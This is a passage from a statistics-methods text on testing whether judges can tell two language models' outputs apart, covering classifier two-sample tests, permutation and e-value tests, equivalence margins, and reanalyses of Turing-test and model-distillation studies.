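The width of a confidence interval also depends on whether the questions are a sample from a larger population or the only ones of interest. Miller treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population, because evaluators usually want to measure a general skill. Wang agrees for most evaluations but points out that the choice of questions adds no error if only those questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions.

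Suppose again that 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates, with a ρ of 0.2 and an estimated advantage of 0.08.

| What the claim covers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts only | at most 0.027, and zero if the models and the judge are deterministic |
| New prompts from the same 100 templates | 0.027 |
| Prompts from new templates of the same kind | 0.051 |
| Requests from real users | unknown |

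The usual formula gives 0.031, which is slightly too wide if the templates are fixed, because it includes differences between templates that would not change in a repeat of the experiment. It is much too narrow if the result is meant to cover new templates. No formula can extend the result to real users unless the prompts are a random sample of what those users ask.

Some published intervals cover only the first case in the table. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which tests models on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. According to Messing, these intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but they separate none when they also account for the choice of tasks and of the software through which the models act.

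If Hasan's claims about this prompt suite cover only new prompts from the same templates, the interval of 0.038 to 0.122 for 1,000 pairs is adequate or slightly too wide. But a reader who wants to know whether fine-tuning makes this student harder to recognize on other prompts of the same ten kinds needs the wider interval for new templates. Computing that interval requires knowing which template produced each prompt.

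## Training, choosing and testing a learned judge

Hasan's pairwise judge needs only instructions, but a classifier must first be trained on labeled responses, which leaves fewer for the test. Training can also fail, and a failed classifier scores near one half even if the two models are easy to tell apart. If an evaluator trains several judges and reports the best score, that score is usually partly luck.

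### The classifier two-sample test

Deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution is called two-sample testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to do it with a classifier:

1. Label every output from one source 0 and every output from the other 1.
2. Shuffle the outputs and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
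4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare this accuracy with the values that chance would produce if the two sources were the same.

If the sources are the same and the test outputs are independent, each verdict has a 1/2 chance of being correct. The accuracy then has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n), where n is the number of test outputs. A poor classifier makes a real difference harder to find, but it does not cause false alarms.

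Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from different subject categories of a machine learning conference. With 138 to 394 test papers, the test using a small neural network had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of categories. When both samples came from the same category, it detected a difference in only 0.2 percent of runs. These categories are much easier to tell apart than a teacher and a well-trained student.

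For a classifier with a true accuracy of 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2)/√(1/4 − ε²)),

where z is 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. More training data usually raises ε but leaves a smaller n. The next table shows the trade-off for 2,000 labeled responses, with invented values for the advantage that each amount of training produces.

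| Responses for training | Responses for testing | Classifier's true advantage | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.02 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.07 | 63% |

The test that uses the best classifier in the table would miss the difference more than a third of the time. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (2021) that splitting the data evenly between training and testing gives the most power for a simple linear classifier and two equally large samples from bell-shaped distributions. Nobody has shown that this holds for neural networks that read text. To look for a good split without affecting the test, an evaluator can set aside part of the training data and check how quickly accuracy improves.

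### What to repeat in a permutation test

A permutation test replaces the formula for chance accuracy with a simulation. The evaluator shuffles the labels many times, measures the accuracy each time, and counts how often it is at least as high as with the real labels. If this happens in 20 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 21/1,000, because the real labeling is included in both counts.

Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels being shuffled. If the classifier learned from separate data, shuffling the test labels is enough. Kim and colleagues also describe a version that pools the training and test data, shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time. Both versions control the false alarm rate. The second may have more power, but it could require hundreds of training runs if the classifier is a language model. If the evaluator used the test labels to choose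 a cutoff, a set of features or a training checkpoint, every shuffle has to repeat that choice.

*The Classification Permutation Test* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov, 2016) explains that even accuracy on the training data gives a valid p-value if the classifier is retrained each time the labels are shuffled. A flexible classifier memorizes much of its training data and scores well above one half, but it memorizes shuffled labels just as easily, so the comparison remains fair. Formulas that ignore this overfitting can be very inaccurate. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov randomly assigned labels to data on 1,003 criminal defendants and fitted a model with 206 coefficients. A standard likelihood-ratio test gave false positives in 34 to 37 percent of cases, when the rate should have been about 5 percent.

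The shuffling also has to match the design of the experiment. If both models answered every prompt, the evaluator should decide at random for each prompt whether to swap its two labels. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov similarly shuffle within blocks when their data are blocked. This can change the result considerably. Suppose a classifier judges 2,000 responses to 1,000 prompts, one at a time, and gives both responses the same label on 900 prompts. On the other 100, it gets both right 62 times and both wrong 38 times. Its accuracy is (900 + 124)/2,000 = 0.512, and the formula for independent verdicts gives a p-value of 0.28. But swapping labels doesn't change the accuracy on the 900 prompts with identical verdicts, so the test depends only on the split of 62 to 38, which gives a p-value of 0.02.

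### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

An evaluator with few responses may not want to reserve any of them only for testing, and can use cross-validation instead. This method divides the data into several parts, called folds, and tests each fold with a classifier trained on all the others, so every response is used for testing once.

The resulting verdicts are not independent, unlike those in an ordinary sample of the same size. With five folds, any two classifiers share three quarters of their training data, and each response that tests one classifier also helps train the other four. As an extreme case, suppose there are 50 responses from each model, each fold contains a single response, and the classifier always gives the more common label in its training data. Removing a response from A leaves 49 from A and 50 from B, so the classifier wrongly answers "B". It is likewise wrong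 about every response from B. The cross-validated accuracy is zero, although the classifier has learned nothing about the text.

Neither the binomial formula nor a t-test on the fold accuracies accounts for this dependence. A permutation test does if it repeats the whole cross-validation each time it shuffles the labels. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues also assign the data to new folds after each shuffle, because shuffling upsets the balance of labels within the old folds (*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, 2016).

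Responses to the same prompt belong in the same fold. Otherwise the teacher's answer may be in the training set and the student's close imitation in the test set. A classifier that memorized the teacher's answer would then tend to label the imitation as the teacher's, so good imitation could push the accuracy below one half.

### What accuracy leaves unused

Testing a learned judge's accuracy is an inefficient way to find out whether two sources differ. Kim and colleagues compared it with Hotelling's test, a classical method that checks directly whether two groups have the same average on several measurements. For normally distributed data that differ only in their averages, the accuracy test needs at least √π ≈ 1.77 times as many samples for the same power. This factor includes the effect of holding back half the data for testing. Rosenblatt and colleagues had deduced a factor of at least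 6.3 from a 2016 draft of the same work, but the published version supports only 1.77.

The loss can be large in practice. Rosenblatt and colleagues reanalyzed brain scans of people listening to voices and other sounds to find regions that responded differently to the two. With the same control of false positives, a test of average activity found 1,232 regions and an accuracy test found 441. Each listener heard only 40 sounds, which makes accuracy a coarse measure. With 40 independent verdicts, 25 right answers have a one-sided p-value of 0.077 and 26 have one of 0.040, so a test at the 5 percent level has a false positive rate of only 4 percent. This coarseness matters little with thousands of verdicts. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022) suggests that splitting the data into training and test sets also reduces power. On a catalog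 of astronomical objects, its test, which uses all the data, missed differences much less often than classifiers did.

Classifiers are still a reasonable choice for text despite these results. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialized test when the likely difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when the data are abundant and complex but the difference is hard to describe. Language model outputs usually fit the second description. Accuracy is also the right measure of how well a particular judge performs, since the distinguishing advantage is defined in terms of accuracy.

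An evaluator who only wants to know whether a difference exists can test the classifier's scores instead of its accuracy. Most classifiers produce a score for each response, and accuracy counts only whether the score falls on the correct side of a cutoff. The ROC curve plots a, the rate of answering "A" on A's outputs, against b, the rate of answering "A" on B's outputs, for every possible cutoff. At each cutoff, the advantage is half the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal a = b. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 1/2 if the scores contain no information and 1 if every output from A scores higher than every output from B.

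If the sources are the same, the AUC has a standard error of √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)) for independent samples of n₁ and n₂ outputs, or 0.013 with 1,000 outputs from each. If the two sources' scores follow normal distributions with equal variance and slightly different means, a test of accuracy needs about 1.5 times as many test outputs as a test of the AUC for the same power, even with the best cutoff. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) similarly reports simulations in which a test based on predicted probabilities matched the power of Hotelling's test, while accuracy tests had less power.

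### Three training runs

For each comparison, Hasan trained the DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers three times. Each run used a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. The classifiers read each response together with its prompt.

Hasan reports each accuracy as an average with a ± value but does not define the ±. If it is the standard deviation of the three runs, dividing by √3 gives the standard error of the average. The multiplier for a 95 percent interval is then 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

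| Student | DistilBERT accuracy | 95% margin | RoBERTa accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.778 ± 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.584 ± 0.119 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, after | 0.598 ± 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.553 ± 0.045 | 0.11 |
| Llama, before | 0.649 ± 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.657 ± 0.049 | 0.12 |
| Llama, after | 0.545 ± 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.499 ± 0.001 | 0.002 |

The DistilBERT results for Qwen are strong evidence that fine-tuning made the student harder to recognize. Accuracy fell by 0.180, far more than could be explained by variation between seeds or by sampling error in a test set of a few hundred responses. The RoBERTa results for Qwen provide almost no evidence either way. The first interval runs from 0.29 to 0.88, so the average accuracy over many training runs could be close to chance or very high.

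An average can also be far from the result of every run. Accuracies of 0.500, 0.500 and 0.752 would reproduce the mean of 0.584 and the standard deviation of 0.119 if Hasan calculated the standard deviation by dividing by three, as some software does by default. The margin would then be 0.36 instead of 0.30. In that case, one classifier learned to recognize the student and two learned nothing. Hasan's definition of indistinguishability depends on the strongest judge, whose advantage would be 0.252 rather than the average of 0.084. Publishing the three accuracies would show whether this happened.

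Narrow margins can also mislead, because the variation between seeds does not include the test set's sampling error. If all three runs used the same 2,000 responses, that error alone adds a margin of about 0.022 to every accuracy in the table. This is about twice the margin for DistilBERT on the fine-tuned Llama student and ten times the margin for RoBERTa.

### When one half means that training failed

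RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.499 on the fine-tuned Llama student may not show that the student is indistinguishable from its teacher, because a classifier that gives almost every response the same label also scores close to one half on a balanced test set. The tiny variation between seeds fits this explanation. If the three classifiers had used both labels often but failed to separate the 2,000 responses, their accuracies would usually differ by more than 0.001.

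The same classifiers have an AUC of 0.527 ± 0.027. An AUC above one half would mean that the scores tend to differ between teacher and student, even though nearly all of them fall on the same side of the cutoff. But the margin of error calculated from the seeds is 0.067, so this result could be chance. DistilBERT provides better evidence of a difference. Its accuracy on this student was 54.5 percent, which is four standard errors above one half if its test set had 2,000 independent responses. RoBERTa therefore probably failed because of its training, and the student's text still contains a usable difference.

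The accuracies by category raise the same suspicion. Seven of the fine-tuned Llama student's ten accuracies are exactly 0.500, as are six of Qwen's. The other values correspond to very small test sets. For example, Qwen's 0.583 on safety-boundary prompts fits 28 right out of 48, and its 0.542 on noisy prompts fits 13 out of 24, neither of which is close to significant.

Hasan notes that the category accuracies for Qwen average only 0.505, although the overall results show a larger advantage, and suggests that the classifiers rely on cues that appear only in the aggregate. This explanation cannot be true of a single classifier on a single test set, because the classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its category accuracies, weighted by category size. Weighted that way, the published values still give 0.505, well below DistilBERT's 0.598.

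The category results must therefore come from other classifiers or other responses. The test sizes would fit a separate classifier for each category, trained on 80 percent of the held-out responses in that category and tested on the rest. The paper does not describe the procedure, so this is a guess. Each classifier would have had only 96 to 192 training responses, and with so little data, a classifier built on a large pretrained model can easily end up giving every response the same label. Under either explanation, an accuracy of exactly 0.500 is weak evidence that a category has no differences.

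Two checks would distinguish a failed classifier from a successful student. The evaluator can report how often the classifier gave each answer and train it the same way on two models known to differ. RoBERTa passes the second check for Llama, since it reached 0.657 before fine-tuning. This shows that the method can work, though it may still have failed on the harder task after fine-tuning.

### The largest of many advantages

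Hasan's measure for a collection of judges is the largest absolute advantage among them, since one successful judge is enough to refute a claim of indistinguishability. But the largest of several estimates tends to be too high, because a judge is more likely to have the largest estimate if sampling error raised it.

The same bias affects anyone who searches a breakdown by category for the largest remaining difference. Suppose the judge is guessing in all ten categories, with 60 independent verdicts in each. Each estimated advantage then has a standard error of 0.065. The largest absolute advantage is below x only if all ten are. This happens half the time when each is below x with probability 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which puts x at 1.83 standard errors. The median of the largest absolute advantage is therefore about 0.12.

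| Estimates compared | Median of the largest, 60 verdicts each | Median of the largest, 1,000 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

So guessing would typically produce at least one category with an apparent advantage well above the 0.081 that Hasan's pairwise judge had overall. If the judge was given 1,000 pairs, Hasan's filtered categories are about this size or smaller.

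The table is for independent estimates. Judges that read the same responses tend to make similar errors, which makes the largest value somewhat smaller. A permutation test can account for this. After each shuffle of the labels, the evaluator recalculates every judge's advantage and records only the largest. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the recorded maximum is at least as large as the observed one.

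### Corrections and fresh data

For ten categories, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.005 or less in each. With 60 verdicts, that means at least 42 right answers, an advantage of 0.20. Without the correction, 39 right answers and an advantage of 0.15 would be enough.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni with slightly more power. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.0053 and 0.02. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, where every p-value is compared with 0.005. The second is also significant under Holm, because 0.05/9 is about 0.0056, but the third is not. Both methods remain valid when the tests are correlated, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni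 is its simplicity.

The corrections limit false alarms, but they do not correct the estimates. A significant advantage in a small category is usually an overestimate, even when the advantage is real. If the judge's true advantage in a category is 0.05, an uncorrected test on 60 verdicts detects it only about 8 percent of the time, and an estimate must be at least 0.15 in absolute value to be significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least three times the size of the true advantage, and occasionally it has the wrong sign.

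Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described this problem in a 2014 article and called the two kinds of error type M, for magnitude, and type S, for sign. They recommend calculating both for a plausible true effect before trusting a significant result. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of language processing research, similarly warns that a badly underpowered experiment comparing models cannot provide useful evidence of a slight improvement in accuracy.

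The evaluator can solve both problems by using one set of prompts to choose the best judge or the most suspicious category, and a fresh set to estimate its advantage. Because the second set played no part in the choice, the ordinary interval and test apply without a correction, although each stage has fewer verdicts. Likewise, an evaluator may keep the best of three training runs with different seeds, provided that the responses used to choose it are not also used to report its accuracy.

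### Stopping early

An evaluator who pays for every judge call may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are significant. With an ordinary test, stopping this way is another form of selection. If the judge is guessing and the evaluator tests at the 5 percent level after every 100 verdicts, up to 1,000, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19 percent.

Tests based on e-values allow such checks. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet at fair or unfavorable odds. A large payoff is evidence against the null hypothesis, because bets at such odds rarely return many times the stake.

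An evaluator can test whether a judge is guessing by keeping a running product that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.2 after every right answer and by 0.8 after every wrong one. These factors are the likelihood ratios for an accuracy of 0.6 against 0.5. If the judge is guessing, the average factor is 1, so the expected value of the product stays at 1. Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses for the same purpose, then implies that the probability of the product ever exceeding 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every verdict and reject guessing as soon as the product exceeds 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. The product is about 3.3 for 58 right answers out of 100, which is weak evidence against guessing, and about 690 for 310 out of 534.

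*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that such a test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without his rule for stopping in favor of the null hypothesis. The test also lets the evaluator continue after a disappointing result, even if this was not planned. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) adds that evidence from an exploratory phase and a confirmatory phase can be combined in this way. However, an evaluator still cannot choose the best of ten judges after seeing the results and keep its e-value, because the selection would favor judges that did well by chance.

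The drawback is that the evaluator has to guess the size of the advantage in advance. If the judge's true accuracy is 0.55, the e-value from a bet on 0.6 does not grow in the long run, because the losses from wrong answers cancel the gains from right ones. The test could run forever without detecting the advantage of 0.05. One remedy is to run several bets at once, for example on accuracies of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.6, and average their e-values, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

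E-values also let the evaluator use every response first to test a classifier and then to train it, instead of fixing a split between training and test data. The classifier assigns each new response a probability q of coming from A. The evaluator multiplies the running product by 2q if the response came from A and by 2(1 − q) if it did not, then adds the response to the training set. If a fair coin chose the source, the expected factor under the null hypothesis is 1, however the classifier was trained on earlier responses. When both models have responded to each prompt, the coin should choose which response to show. *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (2026) cites earlier work on e-value versions of classifier two-sample tests.

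The simple products above still require each new verdict to be a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis, regardless of earlier verdicts. Verdicts from one template can violate this when the null hypothesis concerns a wider population of prompts. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops sequential tests that treat the cluster as the unit, and converts an e-value E into a p-value by taking 1/E, capped at 1. A product of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, which remains valid whenever the evaluator stops.

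## Showing that an advantage is small

Evaluators often want to claim that a judge cannot tell two sources apart, for example to show that an imitation succeeded. Many of them argue in three steps:

1. The judge did not do significantly better than chance.
2. So the judge's true advantage is zero, or too small to matter.
3. So the two sources are indistinguishable.

A small test can miss a large advantage, and another judge may succeed where one has failed. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that the advantage is small or that other judges would fail too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) warns psychologists that researchers often wrongly infer from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. People have used the same inference to decide whether language models passed the Turing test.

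### Turing tests that count a nonsignificant result as a pass

In a Turing test, the two sources are a person and a machine, and the judge is a human interrogator. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each interrogator chat with one partner for five minutes. They divided 500 participants into five groups, so about 100 interrogators met each type of partner. The interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, with a 95 percent credible interval of 44 to 63 percent. Because this rate does not differ significantly from 50 percent, they conclude that GPT-4 passed.

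With one partner at a time, however, 50 percent has no special meaning. The interrogators judged real humans to be human 67 percent of the time, so a is 0.67, b is 0.54 and the estimated advantage is 0.065. Jones and Bergen report that the two rates differ significantly (p = 0.017), which contradicts their title. A simple comparison with 100 games on each side gives a p-value of about 0.06. Their earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), said GPT-4's rate of 49.7 percent fell short of the 66 percent for humans. That is an advantage of 0.08, close to the later one, so the two papers reached different verdicts mainly because they used different criteria.

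In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and a machine side by side and pick the person, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The interrogators were undergraduates or online workers, and some models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. A model passed if interrogators did not identify the human significantly more often than chance. Readers can calculate a confidence interval for each result from the published counts.

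| Model and interrogators | Human identified | Signed advantage | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, no persona, online | 44 of 76 | 0.079 | −0.033 to 0.183 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona, undergraduates | 47 of 65 | 0.223 | 0.104 to 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1, persona, undergraduates | 59 of 108 | 0.046 | −0.048 to 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1, persona, online | 49 of 139 | −0.147 | −0.222 to −0.065 |
| GPT-4.5, persona, both groups | 69 of 254 | −0.228 | −0.279 to −0.171 |

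Jones and Bergen call GPT-4.5 without a persona indistinguishable from humans among the online workers, but add that it did not pass robustly because the undergraduates recognized it. The advantage of 0.079 in the first row is almost the same as the 0.081 that Hasan takes as evidence that a student is still distinguishable. The conclusions differ because Hasan had several times as many verdicts. With 76 games, even a one-sided test would detect a true advantage of 0.08 only about 37 percent of the time.

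Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires confirming a null result. As a check, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 102 of 133 games, an advantage of 0.27. This shows that the interrogators were paying attention and that the test can detect an advantage of that size, but it can still easily miss an advantage of 0.05.

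Jones and Bergen's better evidence is that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real human in 73 percent of games. Low statistical power cannot explain that result, which clearly shows that the model fooled people. But it also makes the model distinguishable, because reversing the interrogators' answers would correctly identify the human 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen raise this objection and reply that some real people also seem more human than others. That is a fair defense of calling the result a pass, but the distinguishing advantage is still large, at 0.228 in absolute value.

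Averaging across groups can also hide a difference. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, calls the overall rate at which Llama was judged human, 56 percent, "statistically indistinguishable" from that of the humans. This figure combines undergraduates, who identified the human in 55 percent of games, with online workers, who did so in 35 percent.

The problem of sample size is most obvious in a Finnish study. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish and declared in advance that it would pass if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times (p = 0.865). Counting an undecided game as half right gives an advantage of 0.014, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.15 to 0.18.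 The model met the criterion, but a study of this size has at least 80 percent power only if the judges' true accuracy is about 73 percent or higher.

Such a criterion rewards small studies. With five games, even five right answers have a two-sided p-value of 0.06, so every machine would pass.

### Equivalence tests

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. An evaluator can show only that the advantage is smaller than a stated value, the equivalence margin m. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true advantage is at least m in absolute value, and the evaluator must reject it to claim equivalence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this change from the usual null hypothesis of no difference as a shift in the burden of proof.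 A small sample makes equivalence harder to establish.

The usual method is TOST, or "two one-sided tests". One test is of the hypothesis that the advantage is m or more, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is −m or less, each at the 5 percent level. We reject both hypotheses exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −m and m. A 90 percent interval is enough for an overall 5 percent level because the true advantage cannot be beyond both limits, so at most one of the tests can reject wrongly.

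An ordinary test checks for evidence that the advantage differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks for evidence that it is within a chosen margin of zero, so all four combinations of results are possible. The next table uses invented counts and a margin of 0.05.

| Right answers | Advantage | 90% interval | Different from chance? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 100 | 0.040 | −0.042 to 0.122 | not shown | not shown |
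| 600 of 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.075 to 0.125 | yes | not shown |
| 1,010 of 2,000 | 0.005 | −0.013 to 0.023 | not shown | yes |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.028 | yes | yes |

Large evaluations often find differences that are statistically significant but within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the two languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, and its margin was 10.

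For Hasan's fine-tuned student, the estimated advantage is 0.081, with a standard error of 0.0214, based on the 534 pairs that passed the swap-consistency filter. The upper end of the 90 percent interval, which is also the one-sided 95 percent upper limit, is 0.081 + 1.645 × 0.0214 = 0.116. This supports the claim that the advantage is below 0.12, but not that it is below 0.10. If the judge saw only 500 pairs before filtering, the upper limit is 0.130, which is too high to support either claim. These limits apply to one judge and only to pairs that passed the filter. For the whole-sample advantage of 0.043, the upper limit is 0.062 with 1,000 pairs and 0.070 with 500.

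Hasan did not set a margin in advance, so nobody can now claim that the student passed at 0.12, but the upper limit is still worth reporting. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for tests of whether language models can report on their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance, so the study reports the tightest margin its data support, which readers can compare with their own.

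### How many verdicts equivalence requires

To pass an equivalence test, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. If the true advantage is zero, 80 percent of estimates fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero. The margin therefore has to be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors wide for 80 percent power. Since the standard error is 0.5/√n, the number of verdicts is

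n = (2.93 × 0.5/m)² ≈ 2.14/m².

| Margin | Verdicts if the true advantage is zero | Verdicts if it is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 214 | about 610 |
| 0.05 | about 860 | about 2,470 |
| 0.02 | about 5,350 | about 15,500 |
| 0.01 | about 21,400 | about 61,800 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for distillation, because a student rarely matches its teacher exactly. If the true advantage equals the margin, the test will pass only 5 percent of the time, regardless of sample size.

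*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has similar tables for showing that a compressed model is about as accurate as the original. Its formula uses 0.84 where the calculation above uses 1.28, and would give about 3,860 verdicts for a margin of 0.02. The value 0.84 is correct when an estimate can miss the target on only one side, but when the true difference is zero it can miss on either side, so the power is about 60 percent instead of the stated 80. The sample sizes in the tables should be roughly 39 percent larger.

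The swap-consistency filter increases the number of pairs needed to show equivalence. At a coverage of 0.534, an evaluator needs about 10,000 pairs to get 5,350 that pass. Testing the whole-sample advantage against the same numerical margin takes about 2,860 pairs, because each conflicting pair counts as zero and adds almost no variance. The result is a weaker claim, however, because a whole-sample advantage of 0.02 corresponds to a filtered advantage of 0.037.

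### Choosing the margin

A slightly wider margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that route text through their components in different ways. With a margin of 0.02 on the models' prediction loss, five of the ten pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the intervals can therefore often get the conclusion they want.

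Researchers justify margins in several ways. In medicine, they may ask patients how they feel. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with back pain start to say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their rating falls by about 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between its stronger and weaker groups of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores.

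A margin can also come from an earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain stimulation experiment, set its margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. If the earlier study had 534 verdicts, this margin would be an advantage of about 0.033. Ruling out any larger advantage would show that the earlier study was too small to detect the effect reliably. It would not show that the effect is harmless, so this method suits replications better than decisions about whether to use a model.

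The margin for a distinguishing advantage should follow from the claim. Someone who claims that fine-tuning removed at least half of the original advantage of 0.158 needs a margin of 0.079, and Hasan's upper limit of 0.116 is too high to support that claim. Like Goldwasser and Micali's sender, someone who wants to hide which of two models wrote a message may object even to an advantage of 0.01. If the concern is a change in behavior, the evaluator can measure the advantage for models altered by a known amount and use those measurements to set the margin.

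The people who would be harmed by a false claim of equivalence, such as customers or a regulator, have the best reason to choose the margin carefully. A developer who wants a model to pass has an incentive to choose a wide margin. At a minimum, the developer should publish the margin, the judging format, and the convention for the advantage before the test. In the neighboring field of model compression, Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

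### From one judge to a list of judges

Passing an equivalence test supports the second step of the argument, for one judge. Moving on to "indistinguishable" requires evidence about other judges, and a cue that one judge misses or misreads may give the answer away to another. In the Finnish study, 23 assessments treated colloquial language as a sign of a human. Two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. A judge who drew the opposite conclusion from the same cue would have been right 15 times and wrong twice. (Segersven and Henttonen found this pattern in the data afterwards, so it needs confirmation in new games.)

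Mitropolsky and colleagues give an extreme example in a proof about their imitation games. Suppose every copy of a model has the same password in its configuration, and the judging model asks for it. An imitator without the password fails immediately, even if its conversation is otherwise perfect. A judge that doesn't know about the password might have no advantage.

If an evaluator fixes a list of k judges in advance, the Bonferroni correction sets each judge's upper limit at an error rate of 0.05/k, which keeps the probability that any of the limits is too low to at most 0.05. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

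Suppose 20 judges each give 5,000 independent verdicts, and the largest absolute advantage among them is 0.010. Each advantage has a standard error of about 0.0071. For a single judge, the evaluator would add 1.645 standard errors to the measured advantage to get a 95 percent upper limit. To cover all 20 judges, the evaluator divides the 0.05 error rate by 20, and the resulting rate of 0.0025 per judge requires adding 2.81 standard errors. The upper limit is then 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030, so with 95 percent confidence, none of the 20 has a true advantage above 0.030.

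| Judges on the list | Amount added to each estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.038 |

The added amount grows very slowly as the list gets longer, so a long list reduces precision only slightly. But a longer list does not by itself make the claim stronger. Twenty versions of one weak prompt are less convincing than three judges that work in different ways, especially if an opponent could easily build a better judge.

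### Judge classes with no complete list

The union bound fails for a class such as "all classifiers of this design" because the classifiers' weights can take infinitely many values, and dividing 0.05 among infinitely many classifiers leaves zero for each. A bound for the whole class depends instead on its capacity, which describes how many different patterns of answers its members can produce. One measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

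Capacity matters because if a class of judges can label 1,000 test responses in every possible way, one of them gets all 1,000 right, even if both sources are the same model. The best sample score then provides no information about the best true advantage. If the dimension d is much smaller than the number of responses n, the sample scores of all judges are simultaneously close to their true values, and the largest error shrinks roughly like √(d/n).

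Even simple classes need a lot of data. A linear classifier that reads 768 numbers per response, a common size for text embeddings, belongs to a class of dimension 769. Setting √(769/n) to 0.02 gives about 1.9 million responses, before any constant factors. For large neural networks, the general bounds are usually too loose to be useful. The evaluator would also have to find the best classifier in the class, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

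The strongest claim is that every possible judge of single outputs has a small advantage, which is equivalent to saying that the total variation distance is small. In 2011, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved that estimating this distance to a fixed accuracy, with no assumptions about the two distributions, takes a number of samples proportional to N/log N, where N is the number of possible outputs. Clément Canonne's 2020 survey of distribution testing covers this result and the easier problem of telling identical distributions from ones that are at least a fixed distance apart, which takes a number of samples proportional to N^(2/3). But a student is almost never identical to its teacher, so the evaluator needs to tell a small distance from a larger one, which is the harder problem that requires on the order of N/log N samples.

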